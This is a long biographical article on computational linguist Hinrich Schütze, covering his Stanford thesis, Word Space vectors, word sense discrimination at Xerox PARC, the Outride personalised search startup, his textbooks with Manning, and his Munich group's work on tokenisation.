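# Hinrich Schütze: career and research from Stanford and Xerox PARC to LMU Munich

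## Who is Hinrich Schütze, and what did he do for his doctorate at Stanford?

Hinrich Schütze is a German computational linguist. Computational linguistics is the study of human language with computational methods, and here it includes natural language processing, the building of systems that handle text. Schütze holds the chair of computational linguistics at LMU Munich, and in 2020 he was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scientific society. He is known for early work in which computers learned about the meaning of words from raw text, and for two widely used textbooks he co-wrote with Christopher Manning.

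The table below combines three published accounts of his career: *Hinrich Schütze*, a profile by Academia Europaea, the European academy that elected him in 2026; a longer curriculum vitae that the academy hosts alongside it; and the *CV* page on his Munich research group's website.

| Years | Post or degree | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1986 | Intermediate diplomas in mathematics and computer science | Technical University of Braunschweig |
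| 1986–1989 | Diploma in computer science | University of Stuttgart |
| 1989 | Research assistant, LILOG project (machine understanding of German) | IBM Germany |
| 1990–1995 | PhD in computational linguistics | Stanford University |
| 1995–2000 | Member of the research staff | Xerox PARC, Palo Alto |
| 2000–2001 | Vice president | Outride (also listed as Groupfire), Redwood City |
| 2001–2002 | Chief technology officer | Novation BioSciences, Palo Alto |
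| 2002–2004 | Chief scientist | Enkata, San Mateo |
| 2000–2004 | Consulting assistant professor of linguistics | Stanford University |
| 2004–2012 or 2013 | Chair of theoretical computational linguistics | University of Stuttgart |
| 2008–2009 or 2009–2010 | Visiting professor | Google, Mountain View |
| 2012 | Visiting professor of computer science | Stanford University |
| since 2013 | Chair of computational linguistics | LMU Munich |

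The sources disagree on several dates. The academy dates the Google visit to 2008–2009 and the research group to 2009–2010, and I found nothing to show which is right. Two versions of his career end the Stuttgart chair in 2012 and the longer curriculum vitae ends it in 2013, but all three place him in Munich from 2013. His large grant from the European Research Council is dated 2017 in the academy's profile and 2018 in the group's list, perhaps because one uses the year of the award and the other the year the project started. The profile dates his ACL fellowship to 2023, but the ACL's own page, which should be authoritative, gives 2022. The longer curriculum vitae also lists him as director of Stuttgart's Institute for Natural Language Processing until 2020, which is probably a mistake, since he had taken up the Munich chair seven years earlier.

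### From counts to word vectors

Most of Schütze's early work starts from the observation that words with related meanings appear near similar words. A program can use this without knowing what any of the words mean. It goes through a large collection of text and counts co-occurrences, or how often each word appears near each of the others. The counts for one word, listed in a fixed order, are that word's vector.

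Suppose a program counts how often "violin", "cello" and "tractor" appear near "concert", "old" and "farm". The numbers here are invented.

| | concert | old | farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| cello | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| tractor | 0 | 30 | 40 |

Each row can be drawn as an arrow in a space with three dimensions. Arrows that point in nearly the same direction belong to words that keep similar company, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar:

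cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃) / (length of v × length of w)

An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives 50 for "violin", 13 for "cello" and 50 for "tractor". The cosine for "violin" and "cello" is (480 + 150 + 0) / (50 × 13), or about 0.97. For "violin" and "tractor" it is (0 + 900 + 0) / (50 × 50), or 0.36. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means the words share no neighbours. "Violin" is close to "cello" even though it is much more frequent, because the cosine doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths.

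This works even if the two words never appear together. In *Ambiguity Resolution in Language Learning*, the book version of his thesis, Schütze (1997) gave the example of five months of New York Times newswire, which contained "astronaut" 70 times and "cosmonaut" 7 times, but never both in the same sentence.

### The thesis and the dispute over innate knowledge

Schütze's advisers at Stanford were Martin Kay, a computational linguist, and Thomas Wasow, a theoretical linguist. David Rumelhart, a psychologist and neural network pioneer, sat on the committee. Schütze says Rumelhart's classes introduced him to the "empiricist" way of thinking about language.

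In his thesis, *Ambiguity in Language Learning* (1995), he asked how a child or a machine could learn to cope with words that have more than one use. "Flies" is normally a verb in "Time flies like an arrow", but it is a noun if there are such things as time flies. "The suit is in Los Angeles" may be about a court case or a set of clothes. By his definition, a form is ambiguous for a process, such as parsing or understanding, if it has several representations for that process and the outcome depends on which one is selected. Ambiguity is common. Of the 40 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, 23 can be more than one part of speech. Yet the accounts he reviewed of how children acquire parts of speech treated each word as if it had only one.

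The technical question was tied to a dispute about how much knowledge of language a learner must have from birth. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that statistics could not explain how people handle new sentences, because a model estimated from recorded utterances would assign the same tiny probability to every sentence missing from the record, grammatical or not. Schütze replied that if you estimated the average and spread of men's heights from a sample of 30, none of them 7 feet or 200 feet tall, you would not conclude that those two heights were equally unlikely. This answers Chomsky's argument in that form, but Schütze still needed experiments to show that a particular statistical model suits language.

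He objected more specifically to the psychologist Steven Pinker's proposal that children are born with categories such as noun and verb and use meaning to find their first examples, for instance by assuming that words for things are nouns. Schütze argued that ambiguous words are a problem for this proposal. A child who has classified "plant" as a noun and then hears "He didn't plant the tulips" has no reason to avoid saying "He didn't the plant the tulips".

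The idea of learning grammar from the distribution of words was old. Zelig Harris, Chomsky's teacher, had made it the core of linguistics in 1951, but he refused to use frequencies and treated any contrast between two words as all or nothing. Schütze dropped both restrictions, but he accepted Chomsky's point that some syntax cannot be learned without access to meaning. A program that only compares neighbouring words can barely distinguish "John is easy to please" from "John is eager to please", although John is pleased in the first and does the pleasing in the second.

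### Word Space, step by step

Schütze took his approach to word meaning from information retrieval, the task of finding the documents in a collection that answer a query. Retrieval systems already represented documents and queries as vectors. In *Dimensions of meaning*, Schütze (1992) proposed representing words and their contexts the same way, but a space with one dimension per neighbouring word has several thousand dimensions, which was a problem. In *Word Space*, Schütze (1993) noted that a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and that most counts of how often two words occur together are too small to be reliable.

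He got around this by counting pieces of words. A fourgram is a run of four characters, such as BAGH in "Baghdad". Five months of the New York Times contained about 95,000 different fourgrams. He threw out those that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and then the redundant ones. For example, BAGH, AGHD, GHDA and HDAD all come from the same word, so one of them is enough. He also threw out fourgrams like TION, which appears in so many unrelated words that it carries almost no information about the topic. That left 6,290, and he cut the 300 most frequent and the 990 least frequent to get 5,000.

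Next he built a matrix, a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. The entry in row i and column j counts how often fourgram i occurs at most 200 fourgrams before fourgram j. Two columns are alike if their fourgrams occur in similar surroundings. Only 2% of the entries were zero, so any calculation on the full table would have been slow.

He therefore shrank it with singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra that rewrites a matrix C as a product of three others:

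C = T S Dᵀ

S has entries only on its diagonal. These are the singular values, sorted from large to small, and each measures how much of the variation in the table lies along one direction. The product of the k largest singular values and the corresponding parts of T and D is the closest approximation to C, in squared error, that k dimensions allow. Schütze kept 97, so each fourgram became a list of 97 numbers.

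The reduction saves space and also smooths out chance variation in the sample. Schütze illustrated this in the book with a separate experiment on British text. "Communist" occurred shortly before "MP" only 5 times, but the reduced matrix implied a count of 105, because other political adjectives occur there freely and the smaller space could not represent the exception. This correction is sensible for a model of English, though it would be wrong as a description of British politics.

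Schütze then made another pass through the text to compute vectors for words from the vectors for fourgrams. Around each occurrence of a word, he took a window of 1,001 fourgrams, added up the vectors of the selected fourgrams in it and scaled the sum to length one. He added these scaled sums over all occurrences of the word to get its vector. The text was 18 months of the New York Times News Service, about 50 million words. He computed vectors for 54,366 words that each occurred in it at least ten times, treating capitalised and lower-case forms as separate words.

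Many of the resulting neighbourhoods look right. The words nearest to "burglar" include "thief" and "mugging". Lower-case "roe" is close to "cod", "squid" and "salmon", while "Roe" is close to "Wade" and "abortion". Others look odd. "Ste.", which the newspaper used mostly in the name of a salmon river in Quebec, has "oyster" and "whisky" as neighbours. "Keeping" has no interesting neighbours because it can appear in text on any topic.

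Schütze then tested the vectors on ten ambiguous words. For each occurrence of a word such as "suit", he added up the vectors of the surrounding words to get a vector for the context. A clustering program sorted these context vectors into between 2 and 13 groups, and he read 10 to 20 members of each group to identify its sense. He then gave each new occurrence the sense of the nearest group. The method was right in 89% of cases for "train" and in 95% for "capital", "suit" and "tank".

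Such figures mean little without a baseline. On the test set that Schütze later used in the book for the same ten words, always guessing the more common sense would have been right 57% of the time for "suit" but 90% for "tank", so the result for "suit" is impressive and the one for "tank" much less so. In one example from the book, a speaker threatened to be on some officials "like a suit jacket throughout the arraignment and the trial", and the program chose the lawsuit sense because of the surrounding legal vocabulary. The mistake shows that the method picks up a sentence's topic but misses nearly everything else about it. Schütze developed the work on word senses further at Xerox PARC, in *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination* (1998).

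### Before and after Word Space

Scott Deerwester and colleagues at the telephone research company Bellcore applied singular value decomposition to text counts before Schütze did. They published their method, latent semantic indexing, in 1990, and Schütze acknowledged that he owed it a great deal. It is better known today as latent semantic analysis. To improve search, they counted how often each word occurred in each document, so that a query about cosmonauts would also find documents about astronauts. Schütze instead counted how often words, or pieces of words, occurred near each other, and used the resulting word vectors to represent contexts and sort them into senses.

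Mathematically the two are closer than they look, as he showed himself. Let A be the table of words by documents, with the decomposition A = U S Vᵀ. Then A Aᵀ is a table of how often any two words share a document, and

A Aᵀ = U S² Uᵀ

The word directions in U are the same in both cases, but the weights are now squared. For the experiments in the book, Schütze counted across whole documents, so what was new there was mostly what he did with the vectors afterwards.

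Neural word vectors became popular two decades later. The best-known program, word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, uses a small neural network instead of a table of counts. The network goes through text and adjusts the vectors a little at a time to better predict neighbouring words. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that one version of this procedure amounts to factoring a reweighted co-occurrence table, which makes it closely related to Word Space. Both methods give each word a single vector, so the lawsuit and clothing senses of "suit" are mixed together, and separating them requires something like Schütze's context vectors.

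### Parts of speech and verbs

A window of hundreds of fourgrams reveals a word's topic but very little about its grammar, so for grammar Schütze looked only at immediate neighbours and treated left and right separately. In *Distributional Part-of-Speech Tagging* (1995), he took the 47,025 different word forms in the Brown corpus and counted how often each of the 250 most frequent words stood directly before and directly after them. The two sides carry different information. "Onto" resembles "into" and "away" in the words that come before it, but in the words that come after it, it resembles "among" and also "reduce", because prepositions and transitive verbs both take a noun phrase on their right.

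Earlier programs had sorted words into classes, which cannot work for "plant", or for "to", which is a preposition in "to Rome" and an infinitive marker in "to sleep". Schütze sorted individual occurrences. He described each one by four vectors placed end to end:

- what usually follows the previous word
- what usually precedes the word itself
- what usually follows the word itself
- what usually precedes the next word

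This gave 1,000 numbers, which singular value decomposition reduced to 50. A clustering program then divided a random sample of 20,000 occurrences into 200 groups, and every word in the corpus was assigned to the nearest group.

Schütze used human annotation only for scoring, where he gave each group the most common tag among its members. The F score combines the share of a program's assignments that are correct with the share of a category's members that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Sorting word forms without context averaged 0.49 over 16 categories. Sorting occurrences in context averaged 0.72, and the score for the infinitive marker "to" rose from 0 to 0.96. When he left out words next to punctuation or rare words, the average reached 0.79. In the full test, numerals scored only 0.09 and "-ing" forms 0.27. The test is lenient because it doesn't penalize a program that uses 200 groups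 for 16 categories for splitting a category into pieces. Schütze noted in the book that it measures only accuracy.

Schütze did not see blurred boundaries between the groups as a defect. The linguist John Ross had argued in 1972 that parts of speech shade into one another. Following Ross, Schütze traced a path through the space from "house", mostly a noun, past "work" and "play" to "go", almost always a verb.

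The third model in the thesis concerns verbs. English speakers say "I told him the news" but not "I whispered him the news", and children learn this with little correction. Schütze trained a neural network on verbs coded by features of their meaning and form. It learned the right pattern for the verbs in its training set and extended it to new ones, sometimes too broadly, without any built-in rule of syntax. Unlike the other two models, it started from ready-made features rather than raw text.

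Schütze concluded that learners need no innate knowledge specific to syntax in the areas he had examined, and that the burden of proof now lay with those who assume it. He allowed that other parts of grammar might still require it. The tagger's errors are the weak spot in his argument. He attributed them to missing information about intonation, meaning and long-distance syntax, and expected a fuller model to fix them, but he did not build one. He also conceded that newspapers differ from what parents say to small children. Melamed and Li opened *Ambiguity Resolution in Language Learning*, their 1999 review of the book, with a related warning that applying one discipline's tools to another is harder than it appears when the models have to account for complex cognitive phenomena. The experiments better support the more modest claim that plain text contains far more usable evidence about grammar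 and meaning than Chomsky's argument allowed.

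## What did he work on at Xerox PARC and in three Silicon Valley companies?

Schütze joined Xerox PARC, the copier maker's research centre in Palo Alto, in 1995 and stayed for five years. There he applied the vectors from his thesis to search. His best-known paper from this period, *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination* (1998), is about ambiguous words, a problem he chose with search in mind.

### Sorting the uses of a word by meaning

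Most programs of the time that dealt with ambiguous words relied on outside resources such as a dictionary, a thesaurus, translated text or hand-labelled examples. Schütze avoided these by working only on discrimination, which means deciding which uses of a word share a meaning, and leaving out labelling, which means saying what that meaning is. Discrimination is enough for a search engine, which must determine whether "suit" means the same thing in the query and in the document but doesn't have to name the meaning.

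The basic procedure is the same as in his 1992 experiments. The program adds up the vectors of the words surrounding each use of a word to get a context vector, sorts these context vectors into groups, and gives a new use the sense of the group with the nearest average. In the new version he counted whole words instead of fourgrams and compared several ways of building the vectors. The one that worked best on average counts how often each of the 20,000 most frequent words in the training text occurs within 25 words of each of the 2,000 most frequent ones. Singular value decomposition then reduces the 2,000 counts for each word to 100 numbers. When the program adds up the vectors for a context, it weights each word by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word, so a word that occurs in every document has a weight of zero.

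Schütze calls the information in these context vectors second-order co-occurrence. For example, one sentence about a lawsuit might contain "judge" and "statute", and another "attorney" and "damages". If the only word they share is "suit", a program that compared their words directly would find no other connection. But "judge" and "attorney" occur near many of the same words elsewhere in the newspaper, so their vectors are similar, and so are the sums.

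An example in the paper uses made-up counts to show how the sums work. "Judge" occurs 300 times near "legal" and 75 times near "clothes", while "robe" occurs 133 times near "legal" and 200 near "clothes". If "suit" appears with both "judge" and "robe", the unweighted sum is 433 for "legal" and 275 for "clothes", which still points to the lawsuit sense. Another made-up table shows why he reduced the vectors. "Gangster" and "criminal" are related, but their cosine is only 0.17 because they belong to different styles of writing and so occur near different words. Reducing the vectors from five dimensions to two raises the cosine to 0.61.

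The clustering program repeatedly assigns each context to the group with the nearest average and recomputes the averages, and a bad starting point can lead to a poor division. Schütze therefore had the program first merge a random sample of 50 contexts into the desired number of groups and start from those. He still ran each experiment ten times and reported the average.

The training text was 17 months of the New York Times News Service, about 60.5 million words. He tested on two other months, because a program in real use has to handle news that appeared after its training. He used the same ten words as in 1992, labelled up to 200 test occurrences of each himself, and left out any sense that made up less than 15% of them. The table compares the percentage of correct assignments for the version that worked best on average with the score from always choosing the more common sense.

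| Word | The two senses | Always the common sense | Two groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | stock of goods / seat of government | 64 | 94 | 91 |
| interest | attention / charge on a loan | 58 | 93 | 91 |
| motion | movement / proposal | 55 | 86 | 82 |
| plant | factory / living thing | 54 | 70 | 54 |
| ruling | decision / exerting control | 60 | 91 | 90 |
| space | area or volume / outer space | 56 | 56 | 75 |
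| suit | court action / clothes | 57 | 95 | 89 |
| tank | combat vehicle / container | 90 | 85 | 92 |
| train | railway cars / to teach | 74 | 73 | 74 |
| vessel | ship or plane / tube in the body | 69 | 65 | 93 |

With two groups, the average is 81%, against 64% for always choosing the more common sense. Six words do much better than that simple guess, but "space", "tank", "train" and "vessel" do no better or slightly worse. Schütze replied that 50% might be a fairer baseline, since a program with no labels doesn't know which sense is more common. That is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know which sense of "train" a sentence uses. The results for ten groups also involve some human work, because he had to assign each group to one of the two senses before scoring. He blamed this step for the poor result on "plant", which had reached 92% in 1992, when he sorted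 the training examples by hand one at a time.

The program failed on "train" for a simpler reason. The context vectors record what a text is about, and people can train for almost anything, so the teaching sense has no topic of its own. The program never found that sense when it used ten groups. Word order would sometimes help, because "interest in" usually means attention and "interest on" usually means money, but the sums don't preserve it. Schütze saw this as a shortcoming of his implementation and suggested adding grammatical clues to the vectors. He also found that no single setting suited every word. For "vessel", a version that selected its 1,000 counting words from the contexts of "vessel" got every test case right.

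He also tested the method on ten artificial words. For each, he merged two unrelated word pairs, such as "Pete Rose" and "nuclear power", into a single word and had the program tell them apart. This saved labelling because the original text contained the answers. The average for two groups was almost 99%, largely because topics as different as baseball and energy are easy to separate. The exception was "wide range" merged with "consulting firm", since "wide range" can appear in an article on any subject. Across all the versions he tried, the program averaged 66% on this pair, against 62% for the simple guess.

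Schütze estimated that the method performed 5 to 10 percentage points worse than programs given minimal human help, such as one typical neighbouring word for each sense. He left tests on more words, and with more than two senses per word, for future work. In 2023 the paper received one of ACL's two Test-of-Time awards for work from 1998, which recognise lasting influence on the field (ACL, 2023).

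### Searching by sense

Schütze had already tried the idea on search with Jan Pedersen, a colleague at PARC. In an ordinary vector-based search engine, each dimension stands for a word. Schütze and Pedersen replaced words with senses, so that a query about a legal suit would no longer match a document about tailored suits. They tested this on about 170,000 Wall Street Journal articles with 25 queries from TREC, a series of public tests for search systems.

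Schütze's 1998 paper reported that searching by sense raised average precision by 7.4%. Average precision measures how close to the top of the results the relevant documents are. Combining senses with ordinary words raised it by 14.4%, probably because the words made up for some of the program's errors in picking senses. The gain was larger near the top of the list. When a tenth of the relevant documents had appeared, the combination was 19.4% better than words alone.

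Other researchers had tried to improve search in similar ways, with little success. Ellen Voorhees found in 1993 that choosing the right sense did not help a program that added related words to the query. In 1994, Mark Sanderson artificially merged words and found that even very accurate disambiguation made little or no difference. Schütze and Pedersen pointed out that most of Sanderson's merged words had one dominant meaning, so there was hardly any ambiguity to remove. In their own experiment, the program ignored rare senses and divided common ones more finely, for instance into office space and exhibition space. Their queries were also longer than Voorhees's, which gave the program more context.

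These explanations are plausible, but the test used only 25 queries on one newspaper. In a later review, *Retrieving with good sense*, Sanderson concluded that most attempts to improve search with word senses had failed. The PARC result is an exception, but it depended on long queries, which was a problem for web search, where people usually type a few words.

Schütze and Pedersen also built a thesaurus automatically from co-occurrence counts and applied it to retrieval, in a paper of 1997.

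### The 1999 textbook

While at PARC, Schütze wrote *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* with Christopher Manning, who had also earned his doctorate in linguistics at Stanford in the early 1990s. MIT Press published it in 1999. The field was then moving from handwritten grammars and rules to programs that estimate probabilities from large text collections, as speech recognition had done earlier. Students who wanted to learn the new methods had to piece them together from conference papers and a few shorter books, and many had trained in linguistics or computer science but not both.

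The book starts with probability, information theory and a short introduction to linguistics, then covers word combinations, word senses, part-of-speech tagging, parsing, translation, clustering and search. One chapter explains how to assign a probability to something that never occurred in the training text, a practical form of a problem Chomsky raised in 1957.

Suppose that "strong" occurs 100 times in a collection, 5 times followed by "tea" and never by "lemonade". Simple division gives "tea" a probability of 5/100 and "lemonade" a probability of 0, so any sentence with "strong lemonade" becomes impossible. An old remedy is to add one to every count. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the probabilities become

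P(tea | strong) = (5 + 1) / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0006

P(lemonade | strong) = (0 + 1) / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0001

Every word now has some probability, but at least 98% of the total has gone to words that never followed "strong". Manning and Schütze explain why this is far too much and work through better ways of setting aside a small amount for those words. Much of the book proceeds like this, from a simple estimate to its flaw and then to a repair. A reader could learn from it how to build a system and how to tell whether it worked.

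Schütze also took part in the same shift as an organiser. According to his curriculum vitae at Academia Europaea, he and Key-Yih Su were programme chairs of the 1999 EMNLP, a conference on empirical methods in language processing.

### Outride

In 2000 Schütze left PARC for a company that some PARC researchers had set up, first called GroupFire and later Outride. eWeek's *Google Buys Xerox PARC Spin-Offs Assets* (2001) lists Jim Pitkow, Todd Cass and Schütze among the founders, dates the company's founding to May 2000 and reports $7 million in private funding from investors including Xerox.

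Work on the product probably began earlier. IT World Canada's undated *Service simplifies Web surfing* describes a trial version released in December by a team of six PARC researchers who had not yet closed their first round of venture capital. ClickZ's *Google May Get Personal* reports that the company took the name Outride in December 2000, so the trial release must have been in December 1999. GroupFire was at first a free service that recorded people's favourite web pages and let them share the list with colleagues. Pitkow, the chief executive, planned to make money by selling personalised search to search engines and web portals.

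Pitkow, Schütze, Cass and colleagues explained the reasoning behind Outride's approach in *Personalized Search* (2002). Search engines of the time gave everyone the same results for the same query. Links between pages helped identify important ones, but they reflected the interests of people who write web pages. A search for "java" mostly returned pages about the programming language, although many users would have expected coffee. This was again a problem of word senses, but Outride looked for the missing context in the user's own browsing instead of in a long query.

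The program appeared in a sidebar of Internet Explorer. It described each user by weights on 1,000 categories from the Open Directory, a volunteer-maintained catalogue of websites. Users could import their bookmarks to get started. The program then classified every page they clicked on and adjusted the weights.

Before a search, Outride's program compared the query with this profile and sometimes added a word. Someone who had been reading about cars and typed "contour" might get "ford" added, because the Contour was a Ford model. The program did this only when the query was similar enough to the profile, because on an unfamiliar topic an extra word could do more harm than good. After the search, it took about 1,000 results from an ordinary search engine, compared their titles and descriptions with the profile and moved the closest matches up. Comparing whole pages would have been better,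 but Outride would have had to index the entire web. Users could also restrict the results to pages they had already seen or to pages they had not.

In October 2000 Outride had eTesting Labs, an outside firm that also helped to design the tasks, test the product. Forty-eight people did 12 search tasks with Outride and one of four other engines, alternating between the two. The tasks were about football, buying a car and planning a trip, and each had a three-minute limit. "Experts" were people who used the internet for more than eight hours a week.

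| Engine | Experts (seconds) | Novices (seconds) | Average (seconds) | Clicks and entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outride | 32.8 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 11.2 |
| Google | 72.5 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 21.2 |
| Yahoo | 85.1 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 22.4 |
| Excite | 75.7 | 91.3 | 83.5 | 23.3 |
| AOL | 92.3 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 23.1 |

The comparison with Google is the most informative, because Outride got its results from Google. The layer Outride added on top must therefore have halved the time. It is much less clear that personalisation was responsible. Pitkow and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks, such as finding a page again, suited features that only Outride had. They also thought part of the gain came from the sidebar, which kept the list of results in view while people looked at the pages.

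A bigger problem is that all the participants used the same ready-made profile, with bookmarks and browsing history related to the test tasks. Pitkow and colleagues noted that this could also have hurt Outride, because the profile did not match anyone's real habits. Either way, the test could not show whether the program could learn a person's interests from scratch, which was the product's central promise. There were also few people per engine, about 12 if the groups were equal, which may be why novices beat experts on Yahoo and AOL.

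On 20 September 2001, Google (2001) announced that it had bought Outride's patent rights, source code, trademarks and domain names for an undisclosed sum. The announcement doesn't mention any staff joining Google. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told ClickZ that Google had no concrete plans for the technology and that it was one of a dozen kinds the company might use. Google introduced personalised search some years later, but none of these sources shows how much of it, if any, came from Outride.

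### Novation, gene literature and Enkata

By then Schütze had become chief technology officer of Novation BioSciences. Very little about this company is on record. His curriculum vitae places it in Palo Alto and a 2002 scientific paper gives an address in San Mateo, but neither describes what it made or sold. In much of his published research from these years, he and Russ Altman, who worked on medical computing at Stanford, applied language processing to biology.

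By then, biologists could measure thousands of genes at once and use software to group those that behaved alike, but many of these groups arose by chance. In *Using Text Analysis to Identify Functionally Coherent Gene Groups* (2002), Raychaudhuri, Schütze and Altman proposed finding the meaningful groups by checking whether the scientific literature connected their genes.

They started with 20,101 article abstracts about yeast and a list of the genes each one discussed. They represented each abstract as a vector, as in Word Space, but this time used weighted word counts. For each abstract, the program found the 20 most similar ones, including the abstract itself. To score a group of genes, it counted how many of each abstract's 20 neighbours mentioned a gene from the group. If the genes share a function, the abstracts about that function will have many such neighbours.

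A few will occur by chance. If 5% of all abstracts mention a gene from the group, one neighbour in 20 should do so on average, and a score of exactly ten has a probability of about one in ten million. The program compared the observed scores with those that chance would produce by means of a standard measure that Schütze's textbook with Manning also covers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(g ‖ h) = Σ gᵢ log₂(gᵢ / hᵢ)

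Here gᵢ is the share of abstracts with score i, and hᵢ is the share expected by chance. The sum is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

The test used 19 groups of yeast genes with a known common function and 1,900 random groups. Fifteen of the 19, or 79%, scored higher than every random group. A simpler program pooled all the abstracts for a group and looked for unusual words. It found only 2 of the 19, even at a setting that accepted far more random groups than real ones. Most genes have several functions, so pooling their abstracts mixes unrelated topics, whereas a single abstract usually covers one.

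Raychaudhuri and colleagues warned that random groups are an easy comparison, because groups from real experiments are rarely random, so they also tested ten groups that other biologists had found in gene measurements and labelled with a function. Seven scored very high. In each of the other three, a yeast database confirmed the supposed function for fewer than half of the genes, so the low scores may well have been right. The method cannot identify the function the genes share, but a biologist can usually do so by reading the abstracts with the highest scores.

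Schütze continued to collaborate with Altman after leaving Novation. *GAPSCORE* (Chang, Schütze and Altman, 2004) presented a program for recognising the names of genes and proteins in text.

From 2002 to 2004 Schütze was chief scientist at Enkata in San Mateo. Financial Planning's author note, *Hinrich Schuetze*, describes Enkata as a supplier of software that helped companies find ways to improve their core business processes. That sounds like the company's own wording, and the note doesn't explain what he did there. According to the note, he had also taught information retrieval and language processing at Stanford and advised its medical informatics group.

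The curriculum vitae at Academia Europaea credits him with 20 US patents over his career. It also lists him as an expert witness in 2009 in IP Innovation LLC's lawsuit against Google, but does not identify which side hired him.

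## What did he do as a professor in Stuttgart and Munich, and what is his role now?

In 2004 Schütze left Enkata and returned to the University of Stuttgart, where he had earned his computer science degree. He became professor of theoretical computational linguistics at the Institute for Natural Language Processing (IMS). According to his curriculum vitae at Academia Europaea, from 2006 to 2012 he was also dean of studies for computational linguistics and deputy speaker of Collaborative Research Center 732, "Incremental Specification in Context". The German Research Foundation funds such centres so that many research groups can spend years on one problem. Linguists and computational linguists at this one studied how vague or ambiguous expressions become definite as context accumulates, a subject close to that of his thesis.

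While at Stuttgart, he also spent time at Google in California as a visiting professor. He later did some work on search with Massimiliano Ciaramita of Google. In a 2011 paper known as *Piggyback*, Stefan Rüd, Ciaramita, Schütze and a colleague tried to recognise names of people, places and companies in web queries. Programs trained on news articles do this badly because a query has only a few words and often no capital letters. Their program sent the uncertain word and its neighbours to a search engine and used the text of the results as extra context. This was another way to deal with short queries, which had limited search by word sense at PARC.

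### The 2008 textbook

In 2008, Schütze published his second textbook with Christopher Manning, *Introduction to Information Retrieval*. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of research at Yahoo, was the third author. The book explains how to build a whole search engine, a broader treatment than the single chapter on search in the 1999 textbook.

It starts with the inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Suppose "violin" occurs in documents 2, 5, 9, 14 and 21, and "repair" in 5, 8, 14 and 30. To find documents with both words, a program compares the first number on each list. If they differ, it moves past the smaller one. If they match, it records the document and moves forward on both lists. Here it finds documents 5 and 14. Every comparison uses up at least one entry, so nine entries need at most nine comparisons, even if the collection holds a billion documents.

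Such a search returns matching documents in no particular order. The next chapters cover compressing the index, ranking the results and measuring how good the ranking is. Later chapters explain sorting documents into categories, clustering, singular value decomposition, collecting pages from the web, and using the links between pages to judge their importance.

The book grew out of courses at Stanford and Stuttgart, and lecturers can choose chapters for a short or long course. Cambridge University Press published it, and the full text is also free online, which helped it spread well beyond those two universities. It predates neural word vectors and today's language models, so a current course has to add them. But search engines still use the inverted indexes it describes, and researchers still use many of the measures of ranking quality it covers. Google Scholar had counted 64,455 citations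 of Schütze's work by September 2022, according to the group's *CV* page, and a large share of them are probably to the two textbooks.

### The Munich group

In 2013 Schütze moved to LMU Munich as chair of computational linguistics and co-director of the Center for Information and Language Processing (CIS). CIS does research and teaches computational linguistics to bachelor's and master's students. In a job advertisement for a post starting in April 2026, LMU Munich named Barbara Plank as the center's other head and said the team had more than 20 doctoral students and researchers from ten countries. CIS belongs to the faculty of languages and literatures, and Schütze also has a courtesy appointment in the faculty that includes computer science, according to LMU Munich.

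His own group consists mainly of doctoral students. LMU Munich's *Group Members* lists eleven, along with a few longer-term staff such as Helmut Schmid, who took his doctorate at the IMS and wrote TreeTagger, a widely used program for labelling parts of speech. By May 2026, Schütze had supervised 32 completed doctorates over his career, with 20 more in progress, according to Academia Europaea. The group's research topics include word formation, languages with little digital text, and the inner workings of language models. The Munich Center for Machine Learning's page *Research Group Hinrich Schütze* describes the group's guiding principle as the view that learning is the key to language processing, as it is for humans. Schütze defended essentially the same view in his thesis.

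The table gives the latest employer on record for some former members. The group's list is out of date for Hofmann and Weissweiler, so their entries come from newer announcements.

| Former member | Worked with Schütze on | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Timo Schick | Rare words, instructing models through text | Microsoft AI |
| Nora Kassner | Facts and beliefs in language models | Google DeepMind |
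| Philipp Dufter | Word vectors for many languages | Apple |
| Masoud Jalili Sabet | Matching words in translated texts | Volkswagen |
| Ayyoob Imani | A model for about 500 languages | Microsoft |
| Leonie Weissweiler | Grammatical constructions, word forms | Leipzig University |
| Valentin Hofmann | Word formation and tokenisation | LMU Munich |

Most of them went to companies. Hofmann, the exception, came back to the same university, and his work is directly relevant to the largest project Schütze has led.

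### NonSequeToR and the case against tokenisation

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program, the tokeniser, normally cuts it into pieces from a fixed list of perhaps 30,000 to 300,000 entries and passes on a number for each piece. One common way to build the list is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry. Common words end up as one piece and rare words as several.

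LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the university's name as an example of tokenisation. The model behind ChatGPT receives "LMU München" as "LM", "U" and "München". The split inside "LMU" has nothing to do with what the letters stand for. The model receives "München" as a single number, which doesn't show that the word has seven letters or starts with M. It can only learn this indirectly, for instance from text that spells words out. If someone types "Muenchen" or "Munchen", the tokeniser may produce quite different pieces, and the model has to learn from examples that they mean the same city.

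The same name can also be given to a model as bytes, the units in which computers store text:

76 77 85 32 77 195 188 110 99 104 101 110

There are 12 numbers for 11 characters because "ü" takes two bytes. The spelling is now explicit, and "Munchen" differs from "München" only where the "ü" was. But the sequence is four times as long as the three pieces, so it takes more computation to process.

The European Research Council awarded Schütze an Advanced Grant, its large award for established researchers, to look for a replacement for tokenisation. The project, NonSequeToR (grant agreement 740516), was worth €2.5 million and began on 1 October 2017, according to Fabio Disconzi's copy of the EU's open data. It was due to end in September 2022, but the final report covers work up to 30 September 2023.

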